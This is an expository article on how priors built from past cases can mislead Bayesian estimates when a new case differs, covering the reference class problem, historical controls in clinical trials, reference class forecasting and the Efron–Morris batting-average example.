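# The cost of subjective priors in Bayesian analysis when a new case differs from past ones

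## How past cases become a prior and how new data change it

In Bayesian statistics, an analyst who wants to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the share of patients who respond to a drug, starts with a probability distribution over its possible values, called the prior. The prior expresses the analyst's uncertainty before seeing the data. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the data to give a second distribution, the posterior, from which the analyst draws conclusions.

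Priors often come from past cases, such as a drug company's earlier trials or a hospital's files. Ignoring that evidence would be wasteful. But when the new case differs from the old ones, the prior can shift the estimate in the wrong direction while the posterior stays narrow. A small example that can be worked by hand shows how this happens.

### A clinic with 20 patients

Suppose that 30 of 100 past patients responded to a treatment. A new clinic gives the same treatment to 20 patients, and 12 respond. The clinic wants to estimate its response rate, meaning the share of its patients who would respond in the long run. The past records give an estimate of 0.30, and the clinic's own count gives 0.60.

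Write θ for the clinic's unknown rate. The usual prior for a rate is a beta distribution, a curve on the interval from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, a and b, and whose mean is a/(a + b). An analyst who takes the records at face value sets a to the 30 responders and b to the 70 non-responders. The resulting prior, Beta(30,70), has a mean of 0.30 and puts 95% of its probability between about 0.21 and 0.39. (Starting from a flat curve and then adding the records would give Beta(31,71), which is practically the same.)

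The data enter through the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data for each possible value of θ. If the clinic's true rate were 0.30, the probability of exactly 12 responses in 20 patients would be about 0.4%. If the rate were 0.60, the probability would be about 18%, so the likelihood at 0.60 is about 47 times the likelihood at 0.30.

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood:

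p(θ | data) = p(data | θ) × p(θ) / p(data)

Here p(θ) is the prior, p(data | θ) is the likelihood and the left-hand side is the posterior. The denominator, p(data), is the likelihood averaged over the prior. It does not depend on θ and only scales the result so that the total probability is 1.

Multiplying the prior by the likelihood is simple for a beta prior and a count of successes, as Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025) show in *The Bayesian Way*, an introduction to the subject. Leaving constants aside, the clinic's prior is θ^29 (1 − θ)^69 and its likelihood is θ^12 (1 − θ)^8. Adding the exponents gives θ^41 (1 − θ)^77, which is the curve of Beta(42,78). In general, a Beta(a,b) prior and y responses among n patients give a Beta(a + y, b + n − y) posterior. The analyst adds the new responders to the old responders and the new non-responders to the old non-responders.

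The posterior mean is 42/120, or 0.35. So the clinic watched 60% of its patients respond and ends with an estimate of 35%. The prior density at 0.30 is roughly 110 million times the density at 0.60, and a factor of 47 in the other direction hardly dents it. The same result comes out more gently as a weighted average of the prior mean and the clinic's own rate:

posterior mean = (100/120) × 0.30 + (20/120) × 0.60 = 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35

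The posterior variance is (42 × 78)/(120² × 121), using the formula in *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018), so the standard deviation is about 0.043. Analysts usually report the spread as a credible interval, a range that holds the unknown quantity with a stated posterior probability. Here the 95% credible interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.44. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, contrasts this with the confidence interval of conventional (frequentist) statistics. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The credible interval instead gives a probability for this clinic's rate, and that probability depends on the prior as well as the data.

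### Why the prior counts as 100 patients

In that average, the prior has a weight of 100 and the data a weight of 20, measured on the same scale. Statisticians call the prior's weight its effective sample size. *Computing the Expected Value of Sample Information Efficiently* (2019) defines this as the number of patients who would have to provide data to match the information in the prior. For a Beta(a,b) prior, it is a + b.

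*Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues, 2019) gives two ways to arrive at that figure. One is to notice that a + b sits beside n in the updating rule and acts as a sample size in the weighted average. The other uses variance to work out how many patients would be needed to estimate the rate as precisely as the prior does. For the clinic's prior, the variance of a single patient's outcome (1 for a response, 0 for none) averages about 0.2079 across the values of θ that the prior allows. Dividing that average by the variance of the prior itself, 0.002079, gives 100 patients.

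Quantities measured on a continuous scale, such as a fall in blood pressure, follow the same rule with normal distributions. Let the prior have mean μ and variance τ², and let the observed value x have variance s². The precision of each is one over its variance, and the posterior mean weights each by its precision:

posterior mean = (μ/τ² + x/s²) / (1/τ² + 1/s²)

The posterior precision is the sum of the prior precision and the data precision, 1/τ² + 1/s². If x is the average result from n patients, and individual results have variance σ², then s² = σ²/n. The prior therefore has the same weight as results from σ²/τ² patients, and this number increases as the prior gets narrower.

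The clinic's figures approximately fit this form. The prior has a standard deviation of 0.046, which gives a precision of about 481. The clinic's rate of 0.60 has a standard error of 0.11 and a precision of about 83. The prior therefore gets 85% of the weight, and the estimate is 0.34, close to the exact 0.35. Sosa and colleagues describe a 1979 result by Diaconis and Ylvisaker that covers a much wider family of models. In these models, the analyst can read a standard prior as the average of n₀ past observations. The posterior mean is then a weighted average of the past and new means, with weights n₀ and n.

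A prior's effective sample size need not equal the number of past patients. The two are equal in the clinic example only because the analyst counted every old patient as much as a new one. Neuenschwander and colleagues discuss a real trial where equal weighting would have been unjustified. The trial compared the antibody secukinumab with placebo in ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. Eight earlier trials had given placebo to 513 patients with the disease, and the share who responded ranged from 12% in one trial to 37% in another. Because the rates varied so much, the next trial's placebo rate could plausibly fall almost anywhere in that range. The model therefore gave each trial its own rate and estimated how much the rates vary between trials. The resulting prior had a mean of 0.26, a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.46, and an effective sample size of about 36 patients.

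Even the effective sample size of 36 patients depends on how it is calculated. Formulas that agree for a beta prior can disagree for priors outside the simple families. An older method gave 57 or 91 patients for the same information, depending on which close approximation to the prior it used. Neuenschwander and colleagues judge methods by a consistency requirement: after N new patients, the posterior's effective sample size should on average equal the prior's plus N. Of the methods they compared, only their own, which gave the 36, meets this requirement.

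### What makes a prior subjective

The prior is subjective even though the 100 records are real, because someone had to judge whether those patients are relevant to the new clinic's patients and how strongly they should count. An analyst who thought each past patient should count a fifth as much as a new one would use Beta(6,14) instead, and the estimate would be 0.45. The records are the same in both analyses, and they don't show which weight is right.

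Gelman and Hennig (2015), in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, observe that people apply "subjective" to whatever an analyst cannot derive automatically from the data at hand. Priors are the standard example, but analysts usually first have to choose which data to analyse and which family of models to fit. Goldstein, in *Subjective Bayesian Analysis*, also holds that the likelihood encodes judgements, as the prior does. A subjective judgement is not necessarily arbitrary. The statistician David Spiegelhalter argues in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist* (2024) that every practical use of probability involves judgement, but that reality can still show a judgement to be poor, as when someone claims to be 99.9% certain of being able to fly off a roof.

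The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026) describes the prior as information from before the study. Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek (2026), in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, prefer this description to talk of subjective belief. This wording fairly describes where the numbers come from, but choosing a prior still requires judgement. The FDA says that deciding how much to borrow from earlier studies means quantifying the uncertainty about their relevance, which takes knowledge of the disease and the drug as well as statistics.

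### Vague priors and the case for informative ones

An analyst can also set the records aside and use a vague prior, which spreads its probability widely so that the posterior depends almost entirely on the data. The simplest choice for a rate is the flat prior, Beta(1,1), which gives equal density to all values between 0 and 1. With this prior, the clinic's posterior is Beta(13,9), with a mean of 0.59 and a 95% credible interval from about 0.38 to 0.78.

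Bayes and Laplace both used constant priors, and the subjective school became a serious force only in the second half of the twentieth century (Berger 2004, *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis*). Later statisticians devised default priors, which come from a formal rule rather than anyone's opinion of the case. The best known for a rate is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½,½), which would give the clinic a posterior mean of 0.595.

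Berger argues for default priors partly because they perform well in repeated use. In a simulated medical diagnosis problem with samples of 20, 95% intervals from Jeffreys priors missed the true value between 2.2% and 2.9% of the time on each side, close to the ideal 2.5%. He also draws on experience with experts. In one large study of fuel efficiency, his team asked trained engineers for their priors, which were at first so narrow that they almost never overlapped. A narrow prior carries as much weight as data from many patients, so this kind of overconfidence can cause large errors. Vague priors, however, can give weight to values that everyone knows are unlikely. The FDA notes that this may greatly affect estimates when the data contain little information about a quantity.

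The argument for an informative prior, one concentrated enough to move the result noticeably, is that it can narrow the interval. With the flat prior, the clinic can only place its rate between 38% and 78%, which is not much use to a doctor choosing between treatments. With the records, the interval is less than half as wide. If the old patients are like the new ones, that precision is justified, and the clinic has it after treating 20 people instead of 120.

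In medicine, needing fewer new patients can determine whether a study happens. Trials in children and in rare diseases often cannot recruit enough patients to stand alone, and Gelman and colleagues point out that priors matter more when data are sparse or noisy. The secukinumab trial gave 24 patients the drug and only 6 a placebo, because it also used data from earlier placebo patients. This made the trial shorter, less expensive and easier to recruit for. The FDA also cites Rebyota, a treatment that prevents repeat infections with the gut bacterium *C. difficile*. The main analysis of its final-stage trial formally included data from an earlier trial, and the agency approved the treatment in 2022.

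The other argument is that a written prior gives critics something to dispute. Ji argues that conventional trials also rely on prior information, because choosing a sample size requires assuming a response rate for the control group and a likely effect size. Those assumptions shape the trial but do not appear as uncertainty in the result. Goldstein compares two people who each get nine out of ten right, one telling whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first, the other predicting coin flips by extrasensory perception. A conventional analysis can treat the two results identically. Goldstein would believe the tea drinker and doubt the psychic, and a reader who disagrees can trace the disagreement to a particular prior probability.

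Disclosing a prior helps only if people examine it, and a company has an obvious interest in a favourable one. Gelman and colleagues propose that analysts state the prior clearly and let readers assess its influence on the result. In the clinic example, the prior has five-sixths of the weight, but its influence can be even greater. The FDA says that if the prior for a children's trial included the results of adult trials at full strength, the adult evidence alone would already meet the usual criteria for success and would often overwhelm the children's data. The agency suggests that it will often be more reasonable to centre the prior on a benefit similar to the one in adults but make it wider, to reflect the doubt about whether children respond in the same way.

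## Which past cases count as relevant

In the clinic example, the analyst treated the 100 old records as a single group. Someone else could have sorted them by age, by severity of illness or by hospital, and each grouping would have given a different prior. In statistics and philosophy, a new case's reference class is the group of past cases to which an analyst assigns it. Bayes' rule doesn't determine the reference class, because applying the rule already requires a prior.

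### The reference class problem

Suppose the new clinic treats only people under 50, and the old records include 40 such patients, of whom 20 responded. Suppose also that 25 of the old patients, all over 50, came from the clinic's region, and that 5 of them responded. The analyst could base the prior on all the old records, on the patients under 50, or on the patients from the region. The table shows the prior from each set and the estimate after 12 of the clinic's 20 patients respond.

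| Reference class | Prior | Prior mean | Posterior mean | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 past patients | Beta(30,70) | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.27 to 0.44 |
| The 40 patients under 50 | Beta(20,20) | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.41 to 0.66 |
| The 25 patients from the same region | Beta(5,20) | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.24 to 0.52 |

The estimate ranges from 35% to 53% depending on the class. An analyst could defend the second class by arguing that age affects response, and the third by arguing that local doctors diagnose and refer patients in their own way. The full set of records gives the narrowest interval, but all 100 patients in it differ from the clinic's patients in age, region or both.

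The English logician John Venn described this difficulty in the nineteenth century. In his invented example, nine in ten English people who go to live in Madeira are harmed by it, while nine in ten people with consumption (tuberculosis) benefit. John Smith is English and has consumption. Should he go? Both statistics could be true whether English consumptives nearly all recover there or nearly all die. Venn thought that anyone forced to choose would go by the state of Smith's lungs and ignore his birthplace, but that choice draws on medical knowledge that neither statistic contains.

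The choice is easier when one class lies inside another, as the under-50s lie inside the full set of patients. A narrower class resembles the new case more closely but contains fewer cases, so Venn advised widening the class until the gain in numbers no longer makes up for the loss in similarity. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, proposed the firmer rule of using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. Under his rule, the clinic would use the 40 younger patients rather than all 100, if 40 are enough for reliable statistics. The rule doesn't settle the choice between the younger patients and the local ones, because neither group contains the other. The clinic would naturally look for data on young local patients, but its own 20 are the only ones on record.

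In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Hájek argues that the problem affects every leading interpretation of probability, including the subjective one, and not only the view that defines probability as a frequency within a class. A strict subjectivist can avoid it by accepting any set of beliefs that obeys the rules of probability. But such beliefs need not reflect any evidence about Madeira, so John Smith cannot rely on them for advice. Most subjectivists therefore add that a person who knows the relevant frequencies should base their beliefs on them, and then they have to say which frequencies are relevant.

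*Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) comes to a similar conclusion in response to Fuller, a philosopher who had proposed treating probabilities about individual cases as credences, or degrees of belief. It argues that this changes what the number means without showing which objective facts should constrain it. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025), purely statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem across a large set of predictions but can't solve it for one individual. This gives the clinic little help, because it has only one rate to estimate.

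### What exchangeability assumes

Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the subjective school, made the judgement of relevance precise. A person regards a set of cases as exchangeable if reordering them would not change the probability that the person assigns to any pattern of results. For three exchangeable patients, with R for a response and N for none, the patterns RRN, RNR and NRR all have the same probability. With a flat prior on the response rate, each has probability 1/12.

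Exchangeable cases are usually dependent, so past cases can inform new ones. With the same flat prior, the first patient has a 1/2 chance of responding, but if the first two respond, the third has a 3/4 chance.

De Finetti proved that if someone regards a sequence of yes-or-no results as exchangeable, however far it continues, then the probability of any particular sequence of n results with s responses must have the form

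p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θ^s (1 − θ)^(n−s) dF(θ)

The right-hand side is the likelihood from the clinic example averaged over a distribution F, which acts as the prior. So an analyst who judges only that the order of the patients doesn't matter can calculate as if patients responded independently at a fixed rate θ, without having to assume that they do.

The theorem leaves the analyst to choose the shape of F and which cases belong in the sequence. The second choice is another form of the reference class problem. To give the 100 old records full weight, the analyst has to regard all 120 patients, past and new, as exchangeable. An analyst who believes that younger people respond more often cannot do this, because age then helps predict the result. The analyst could still regard patients of similar age as exchangeable with one another.

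Exchangeability describes what an analyst knows, so two competent people can disagree about it without either making a logical error. Someone who has the 100 results but not the patients' ages may reasonably treat the patients as interchangeable and arrive at 35%, while a colleague who has seen the ages may not.

In drug research, *A review of dynamic borrowing methods with applications in pharmaceutical research* (Lesaffre, Qi and colleagues, 2024) advises against simply pooling old and new patients in most cases, because full exchangeability is often too strong an assumption. It cites an earlier review in which 8 of 58 papers on using historical data pooled the data completely. A weaker assumption, used in the model behind the secukinumab prior, is that whole studies are exchangeable and each has its own rate.

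### What makes past cases less relevant

To judge exchangeability, an analyst has to ask what could make the old results differ from the new ones. In 1976 the medical statistician Stuart Pocock published six conditions for using past control patients, who received the standard treatment or a placebo, in a new trial. As Lesaffre and colleagues summarise them, the past patients must have had exactly the same treatment as the new controls, in a recent study with the same entry requirements and methods of evaluation. Their important characteristics should be comparable to those of the new controls, and largely the same investigators in the same organisation should have run the study. There must also be no other reason to expect different results. The FDA's 2026 draft guidance mentions many of the same features, including the population, the way results are measured, the age of the data and changes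 in standard care.

Patients with the same diagnosis can differ greatly from one trial to another. Pocock's textbook *Clinical Trials* (1983) describes 20 trials of one drug, 5-FU, given by rapid injection for advanced bowel cancer. The share of patients who responded ranged from 8% to 85%. Small trials produced those extremes, but even the six largest, with 40 to 150 patients each, ranged from 11% to 55%. Pocock thought the rates varied probably mainly because some doctors kept the drug as a last resort while others gave it as soon as they found advanced cancer.

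Past cases can differ in how they were measured, as well as in the patients themselves. Pocock cites a study in which three consultant cardiologists independently read the same heart tracings from 1,252 patients. All three identified a heart attack in 125 cases, and only one or two did in another 132. A past heart attack rate therefore depends partly on who read the tracings.

The date of a past case matters because medicine changes. *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcomes in randomised trials* (Moroz, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) lists better antibiotics, surgery and radiotherapy among the things that can change results in childhood cancer. New scanning methods can also change results, without helping anyone. If a better scan finds small secondary tumours in patients whom doctors would once have classed as early-stage, those patients move to the advanced group. The early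 group loses its sickest members and the advanced group gains relatively healthy ones, so average survival rises in both. Earlier diagnosis also makes survival look longer, because survival is measured from diagnosis.

The kind of patients a trial recruits can change even when its protocol stays the same. In a large American trial in prostate cancer, patients on placebo and patients on oestrogen survived equally well. But when researchers compared placebo patients from the first two and a half years with oestrogen patients from the next two and a half, oestrogen appeared to improve survival significantly. The trial had recruited more old and frail patients in its early years under the same protocol, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for age and general condition.

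Few studies could meet all six of Pocock's conditions. Lesaffre and colleagues point out that the conditions would rule out any use of adult data in a children's trial, since adults are by definition a different population. Hatswell and colleagues (2020), in *Summarising salient information on historical controls*, replace the conditions with a set of questions about how the old and new studies differ. They expect the answers to show that simple pooling is rarely suitable. They don't turn the answers into a score, because one major difference alone can make a comparison worthless.

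Many researchers say little about their choice of past cases. *Design, Conduct, and Analysis of Externally Controlled Trials* (2025) examined trials published from 2010 to 2023 that took their controls from outside the trial. About 90% used data from an earlier period, and about 36% gave a reason for using outside controls. Only 16% had specified those controls in the study protocol. If researchers choose the comparison group after seeing the results, they can pick the one that makes the treatment look best.

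### How far new cases depart from old ones

The most direct way to measure drift is to compare cases in which nothing was supposed to change. In 1977, Pocock found 19 such pairs in the records of three American cancer research groups. In each pair, the same group had given the same treatment in two consecutive trials, so the earlier trial was close to an ideal past case for the later one. Yet the change in death rate from one trial to the next ranged from a fall of 46% to a rise of 24%. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.02) in four of the 19 pairs, whereas chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average.

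Moroz and colleagues searched for randomised trials in childhood cancer and found 47 control groups with both a predicted and an actual result. Trial planners had made the predictions when choosing their sample sizes, usually from the results of earlier patients. The children did better than predicted in 34 groups, worse in 12, and as predicted in one. On average the actual figure was 3.8 percentage points higher than the prediction (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 7.0), but the differences ranged from 23 points lower to 34 points higher. Eighteen of the 47 predictions were wrong by 10 points or more.

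These errors would have made new treatments look better than they should. The median new treatment was 2 points better when compared with the actual control patients, but would have appeared 6.5 points better when compared with the predicted figure. Adding 3.8 points to every prediction would correct the average but make the 12 overoptimistic predictions worse. The study assumes that planners would have used the same figures as their historical controls, but a planner may have had other reasons for choosing a cautious number.

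Deeks, Dinnes and colleagues (2003), in *Evaluating non-randomised intervention studies*, isolated the effect of the control group by building thousands of artificial studies from the patient records of two large randomised trials. One trial, the International Stroke Trial, had tested aspirin in many countries. For a historical comparison, the researchers took aspirin patients from the second half of the trial and control patients from the first half, within the same region. They then repeated the comparison with control patients from the second half, as a randomised trial would have done.

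Averaged over 14 regions, the two methods gave almost the same odds ratio, 0.88 with historical controls and 0.89 with randomised ones (a value below 1 favours aspirin). But in individual regions they could differ widely. In Sweden the historical comparisons gave 0.44 and the randomised ones 0.94, and 81% of the Swedish historical studies found a statistically significant benefit. In Scotland the error went the other way, with 1.23 from historical comparisons and 0.78 from randomised ones. Historical controls would therefore have badly misled a Swedish or Scottish researcher, even though the overall average makes them look safe.

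In the aspirin trial, controls from the same period but a different region did worse still. They made the results 2.5 times as variable as those of randomised studies, and half of the comparisons were statistically significant, against 9% with randomisation. In the second trial, which tested surgery on the carotid artery in the neck, controls from other regions made the results only about 1% more variable. The effect of using controls from another region can therefore differ widely between two trials in the same branch of medicine. Both trials concern stroke, so these figures can't be applied to other fields.

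The prostate cancer researchers successfully adjusted for known differences, but none of the four adjustment strategies that Deeks and colleagues tried adequately removed the bias. One common method, logistic regression, increased the bias on average. Adjustment worked properly only when a single known factor had determined who received which treatment, which is unrealistic. Pocock had argued in his textbook that adjustment may correct for differences in how patients are selected, but can't correct for changes in how they are treated and assessed.

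None of this means that old cases are useless, since a small new study has large errors of its own. The statistician Paul Meier worked out in 1975 how much drift an investigator can tolerate, and Pocock reproduces the result. Suppose N new patients are available, along with H past controls. The investigator can give all N patients the new treatment and compare them with the past controls, or divide the N patients at random into two equal groups. Let τ² be the variance of an individual patient's result and σ² the variance of the drift between old and new controls. The variance of the estimated treatment effect is then

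- τ²/N + τ²/H + σ² with past controls
- 4τ²/N with randomised groups

Past controls are therefore better when σ² is less than 3τ²/N − τ²/H.

For a response rate near 30%, τ² is about 0.21. With 100 past controls and 20 new patients, using the past controls gives a more accurate estimate than randomisation if the drift has a standard deviation below about 17 percentage points. With 200 new patients, the limit falls to about 3 points. In the childhood cancer data, the confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 11 points across the 47 control groups. Chance variation within groups of about 110 children explains some of that, leaving roughly 10 points of drift. With that much drift, past controls would be more accurate than randomisation only in trials with fewer than about 50 patients. Even that limit is too high, because Meier's rule assumes that drift is equally likely in either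 direction, and in childhood cancer it mostly favoured the new treatment.

Pocock accepted that some historical comparisons give the right answer. His objection was that he could see no way of telling which ones.

### Forecasts made before any data exist

The planners of those childhood cancer trials had to predict results before treating any patients. People who estimate the cost of a railway or the length of a research project also have to make forecasts before the work begins. At that stage there are no data from the new case to update the prior, so the choice of past cases largely determines the forecast.

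The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo described two ways of making such forecasts in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). The inside view starts from the details of the case, such as the tasks, the staff and the schedule. The outside view ignores most of those details and uses the outcomes of similar cases. Their best-known example is a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum. Its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months, but they took eight years. After they gave their estimates, Kahneman asked one of them, a curriculum expert, how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. The expert had already known this when giving an estimate similar to everyone else's.

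Kahneman and Lovallo argue that planners tend to imagine a project going more or less as intended. Each possible mishap may be unlikely, but there are so many that some will probably happen. The record of past projects includes the effects of such mishaps, even ones no planner would have thought of.

In a four-year series of forecasting tournaments for the US intelligence community, some participants received less than an hour of training that taught them to look for comparable past cases. Welton Chang, Philip Tetlock and colleagues reported in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016) that training improved accuracy by 6% to 11% compared with an untrained group. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. The training also covered other techniques, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to looking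 for past cases.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a scholar of large projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster picks a class of finished projects, works out how far their costs exceeded the estimates, and raises the new estimate accordingly. In 2004, British government guidance applied this method to transport projects. Its class of 46 rail projects implied adding 40% to the basic estimate for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance.

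An early use was for a tram line in Edinburgh, which its promoters estimated would cost £320 million, including £64 million for contingencies. In October 2004, a review by the engineering firm Arup applied the rail figures and estimated that £357 million had an even chance of being enough and £400 million had an 80% chance. The tram opened in 2014, three years late, at a cost of £776 million, or about £628 million in 2004 prices. The outside view had moved the estimate in the right direction, but the final cost was still 57% above the £400 million figure.

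One overrun can't refute an 80% forecast, which allows for failure one time in five. But the tram was known to differ from its reference class. The guidance measured overruns from the formal decision to build, and the Edinburgh project had not yet reached that stage. Early estimates tend to leave more out, so Arup warned in its review that its figures were probably too low.

A different choice of class could have made the forecast worse. The same guidance recommended adding only 32% to the estimated cost of a road project for an 80% chance of staying within budget. The reviewers could have classed the tram as roadworks, because it runs along city streets and building it involves digging them up and moving the pipes underneath. They would then have suggested about £337 million. A promoter who wants a low figure can make a reasonable argument for that class, so the outside view corrects the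 promoter's optimism only if someone else chooses the class.

Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, have argued over this weakness for years. They call it "reference class tennis" when each side answers the other's comparison with a different one. In a prominent example, a debate about the effects of advanced AI, the economist Robin Hanson compared it with the arrival of farming and of industry, while the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that its causes were too different for those precedents to be much of a guide. In a 2010 post, Yudkowsky accepted the outside view, which means predicting from similar past cases, for familiar, repeated tasks but objected to using it to end an argument about something new. An appeal to past cases assumes the point in dispute when people disagree about whether the new case works like the old ones.

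Hanson's side reasonably answers that detailed causal arguments about new things also have a poor record, and that the people who make them are seldom the best judges of them. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo made a more practical suggestion on the forum, which was to drop the phrase "outside view" and name the method used. People had begun to use the phrase for all sorts of methods, including extending trends, trusting experts and drawing loose analogies, although the evidence for the outside view came mostly from forecasts based on actual classes of past cases. For a forecast like Edinburgh's, naming the method means listing the 46 projects, so that a critic can ask how many of them were trams.

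## What a prior costs when the new case is unlike the old ones

Suppose an analyst bases a prior on a set of past cases, and the new case turns out to be unlike them. For a quantity measured on a continuous scale, the analyst can use simple algebra to calculate the expected error and how far the new case can be from the past ones before the prior is no longer worth using.

### The error at each distance

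The analyst has a result x from the new case, with standard error s (the typical size of its chance error). The prior is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation t, and the true value lies a distance d from μ. The analyst doesn't know d, but we can work out what would happen at each possible value.

In the weighted average that gives the posterior mean, the prior's weight is

w = s²/(s² + t²)

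The data get the remaining weight, 1 − w. If the analyst could repeat the study many times on the same case, x would vary around the true value with variance s², and its contribution to the estimate would vary with variance (1 − w)²s². The prior mean stays where it is and pulls every estimate away from the truth by the same amount, w × d. The average squared distance between estimate and truth, which statisticians call the mean squared error, is the variance plus the square of that pull:

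mean squared error = (1 − w)²s² + w²d²

An analyst who uses the data alone has a mean squared error of s², wherever the truth lies. So the prior helps only while

(1 − w)²s² + w²d² < s²

Moving the first term to the right and dividing by w² gives d² < (2/w − 1)s². Since 1/w is (s² + t²)/s², this simplifies to

d² < s² + 2t²

The break-even distance grows with s because a noisy study's estimate is easy to improve on, and with t because a wide prior moves the estimate only a little.

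For example, let s = 1 and t = 0.5. The prior then has 80% of the weight, and the mean squared error is 0.04 + 0.64d², compared with 1 for the data alone. The last column of the table gives the coverage of the 95% credible interval, which is how often the interval would contain the true value if the analyst repeated the study at that distance.

| Distance d from the prior mean | Mean squared error | Coverage of the 95% credible interval |
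|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | nearly 100% |
| 1 | 0.68 | about 65% |
| 1.22 (break-even) | 1.00 | about 30% |
| 1.5 | 1.48 | about 5% |

At d = 0, the prior is centred on the truth, and the only error comes from noise in the data, which get a fifth of the weight. At d = 1, the prior pulls the estimate 0.8 away from the truth on average, but the estimate varies so little from one study to the next that it is still more accurate than the data alone. At d = 1.5, the pull is 1.2, and the low variation no longer makes up for it, so the data alone would be more accurate.

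Coverage falls much faster than accuracy as the truth moves away from the prior mean. The posterior standard deviation is 0.45 at every distance, so the interval always extends 0.88 either side of the estimate. The estimate varies with a standard deviation of only 0.2. When the prior is centred on the truth, the interval misses only if the estimate is off by more than four of those standard deviations, which practically never happens. At d = 1, the estimate is 0.8 from the truth on average, just under 0.88, and about a third of the intervals miss. At d = 1.5, it is 1.2 away on average. The interval then contains the truth only if chance puts the data at least 1.6 standard errors farther from the prior mean than the truth is, which happens about one time in 20.

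At the break-even distance, the prior does not make the estimate worse by the usual measure, but the 95% interval misses the true value about 70% of the time. In a drug trial, this kind of error can lead to a false positive.

### Best on average, worse for some

Textbooks prove that the posterior mean is the most accurate estimate available, which seems hard to square with the last row of the table. The proof is short. Once the data are in, the expected squared error of any estimate g, according to the posterior, is

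posterior variance + (g − posterior mean)²

The second term is zero only when g is the posterior mean. This is true for any data, so no other rule has a smaller average error over cases drawn from the prior.

In the worked example, such cases have an average d² of t², or 0.25, so their average error is 0.04 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.2, four-fifths less than with the data alone. Only about one case in 70 lies beyond the break-even distance. Average coverage is exactly 95%, because coverage is higher than that for the many cases near the prior mean and much lower for the few far from it.

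The theorem averages over cases, while each row of the table assumes one true value, so the two results are compatible. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, a textbook chapter, calculates both for the same estimator. An insurer or a national health service that handles thousands of cases might reasonably care only about the average. But the clinic with 20 patients has one response rate to estimate, and if its patients are unusual, good estimates for other clinics don't help them.

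The prior can also be wrong by a fair amount and still help on average. In the example, it helps overall as long as the average d² across the cases the analyst meets is below 1.5. The cases could therefore be spread almost two and a half times as widely as the prior assumes before the analyst would do better, on average, to ignore it.

### Roberto Clemente's batting average

The best-known illustration uses baseball batting averages. A player's batting average is the share of official attempts, called at bats, that end in a hit. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, took 18 players who each had 45 at bats early in the 1970 season and predicted their averages for the rest of it. They included one exceptional hitter, Roberto Clemente, as a hard test.

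Efron and Morris used the 18 early averages to estimate how widely the players' true abilities varied, and that spread determined how far they pulled each player's estimate towards the group mean. On a transformed scale where each early average has a standard error of about 1, the estimated prior had a standard deviation of 0.514 and a weight of 79%, almost the same as in the worked example.

Pulling the players together cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01, and 15 of the 18 predictions improved. Even predicting the group mean for everyone would have worked well. By the figures of Pericchi and Perez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, it would have removed about two-thirds of the error of the players' own averages. Four of the players show how the gains and losses fell:

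| Player | First 45 at bats | Prediction with the prior | Rest of the season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .222 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |

Clemente's own early average was .054 too high and the prediction with the prior was .056 too low, so the prior made the prediction slightly worse. On the transformed scale he was about 1.2 from the group mean, just inside the break-even distance of 1.24, where the formula gives almost no expected gain or loss. (A later version of the calculation skips the transformation and predicts .294, which is slightly closer than his early average of .400.) The method therefore did little harm that season to Clemente, its famous victim, but it gave him none of the benefit it gave his colleagues. A better hitter would have lost more.

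The same prior worked better for Thurman Munson. He was also an above-average hitter that year, but he had started badly, so the pull towards the mean partly corrected for his bad luck. His estimate still had the largest error of the 18, though the prior had halved that error on the transformed scale.

In *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, Efron (2010) called this difficulty the "Clemente problem" because a low total error can hide poor results for unusual cases like Clemente. Anyone who followed baseball already knew from earlier seasons that he was exceptional. Given that knowledge, the 18 players were not exchangeable, and the group was the wrong reference class for Clemente, though it suited most of the others.

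As Pericchi and Perez point out, a normal prior moves every player's estimate, ordinary or extraordinary, the same proportion of the way to the mean. A wider prior would help Clemente but lose some of the benefit for everyone else. Their normal-prior models also produced 80% prediction intervals that missed his .346. An 80% interval should miss about one player in five, but a baseball fan could have guessed that Clemente would be one of them. Statisticians have since designed estimators that limit how far the prior can move an estimate.

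The consequences look more serious outside sport. Efron (2010), in *Rejoinder*, supposes that the averages are cure rates for 18 experimental drugs against a terrible disease. Lowering the best drug's estimated cure rate from 0.400 to 0.294 could lead someone to abandon it, and smaller errors for the other 17 wouldn't make up for that loss. Pericchi and Perez mention a similar complaint about hospital ratings, that a hospital with a perfect record can be marked down because a couple of others did badly.

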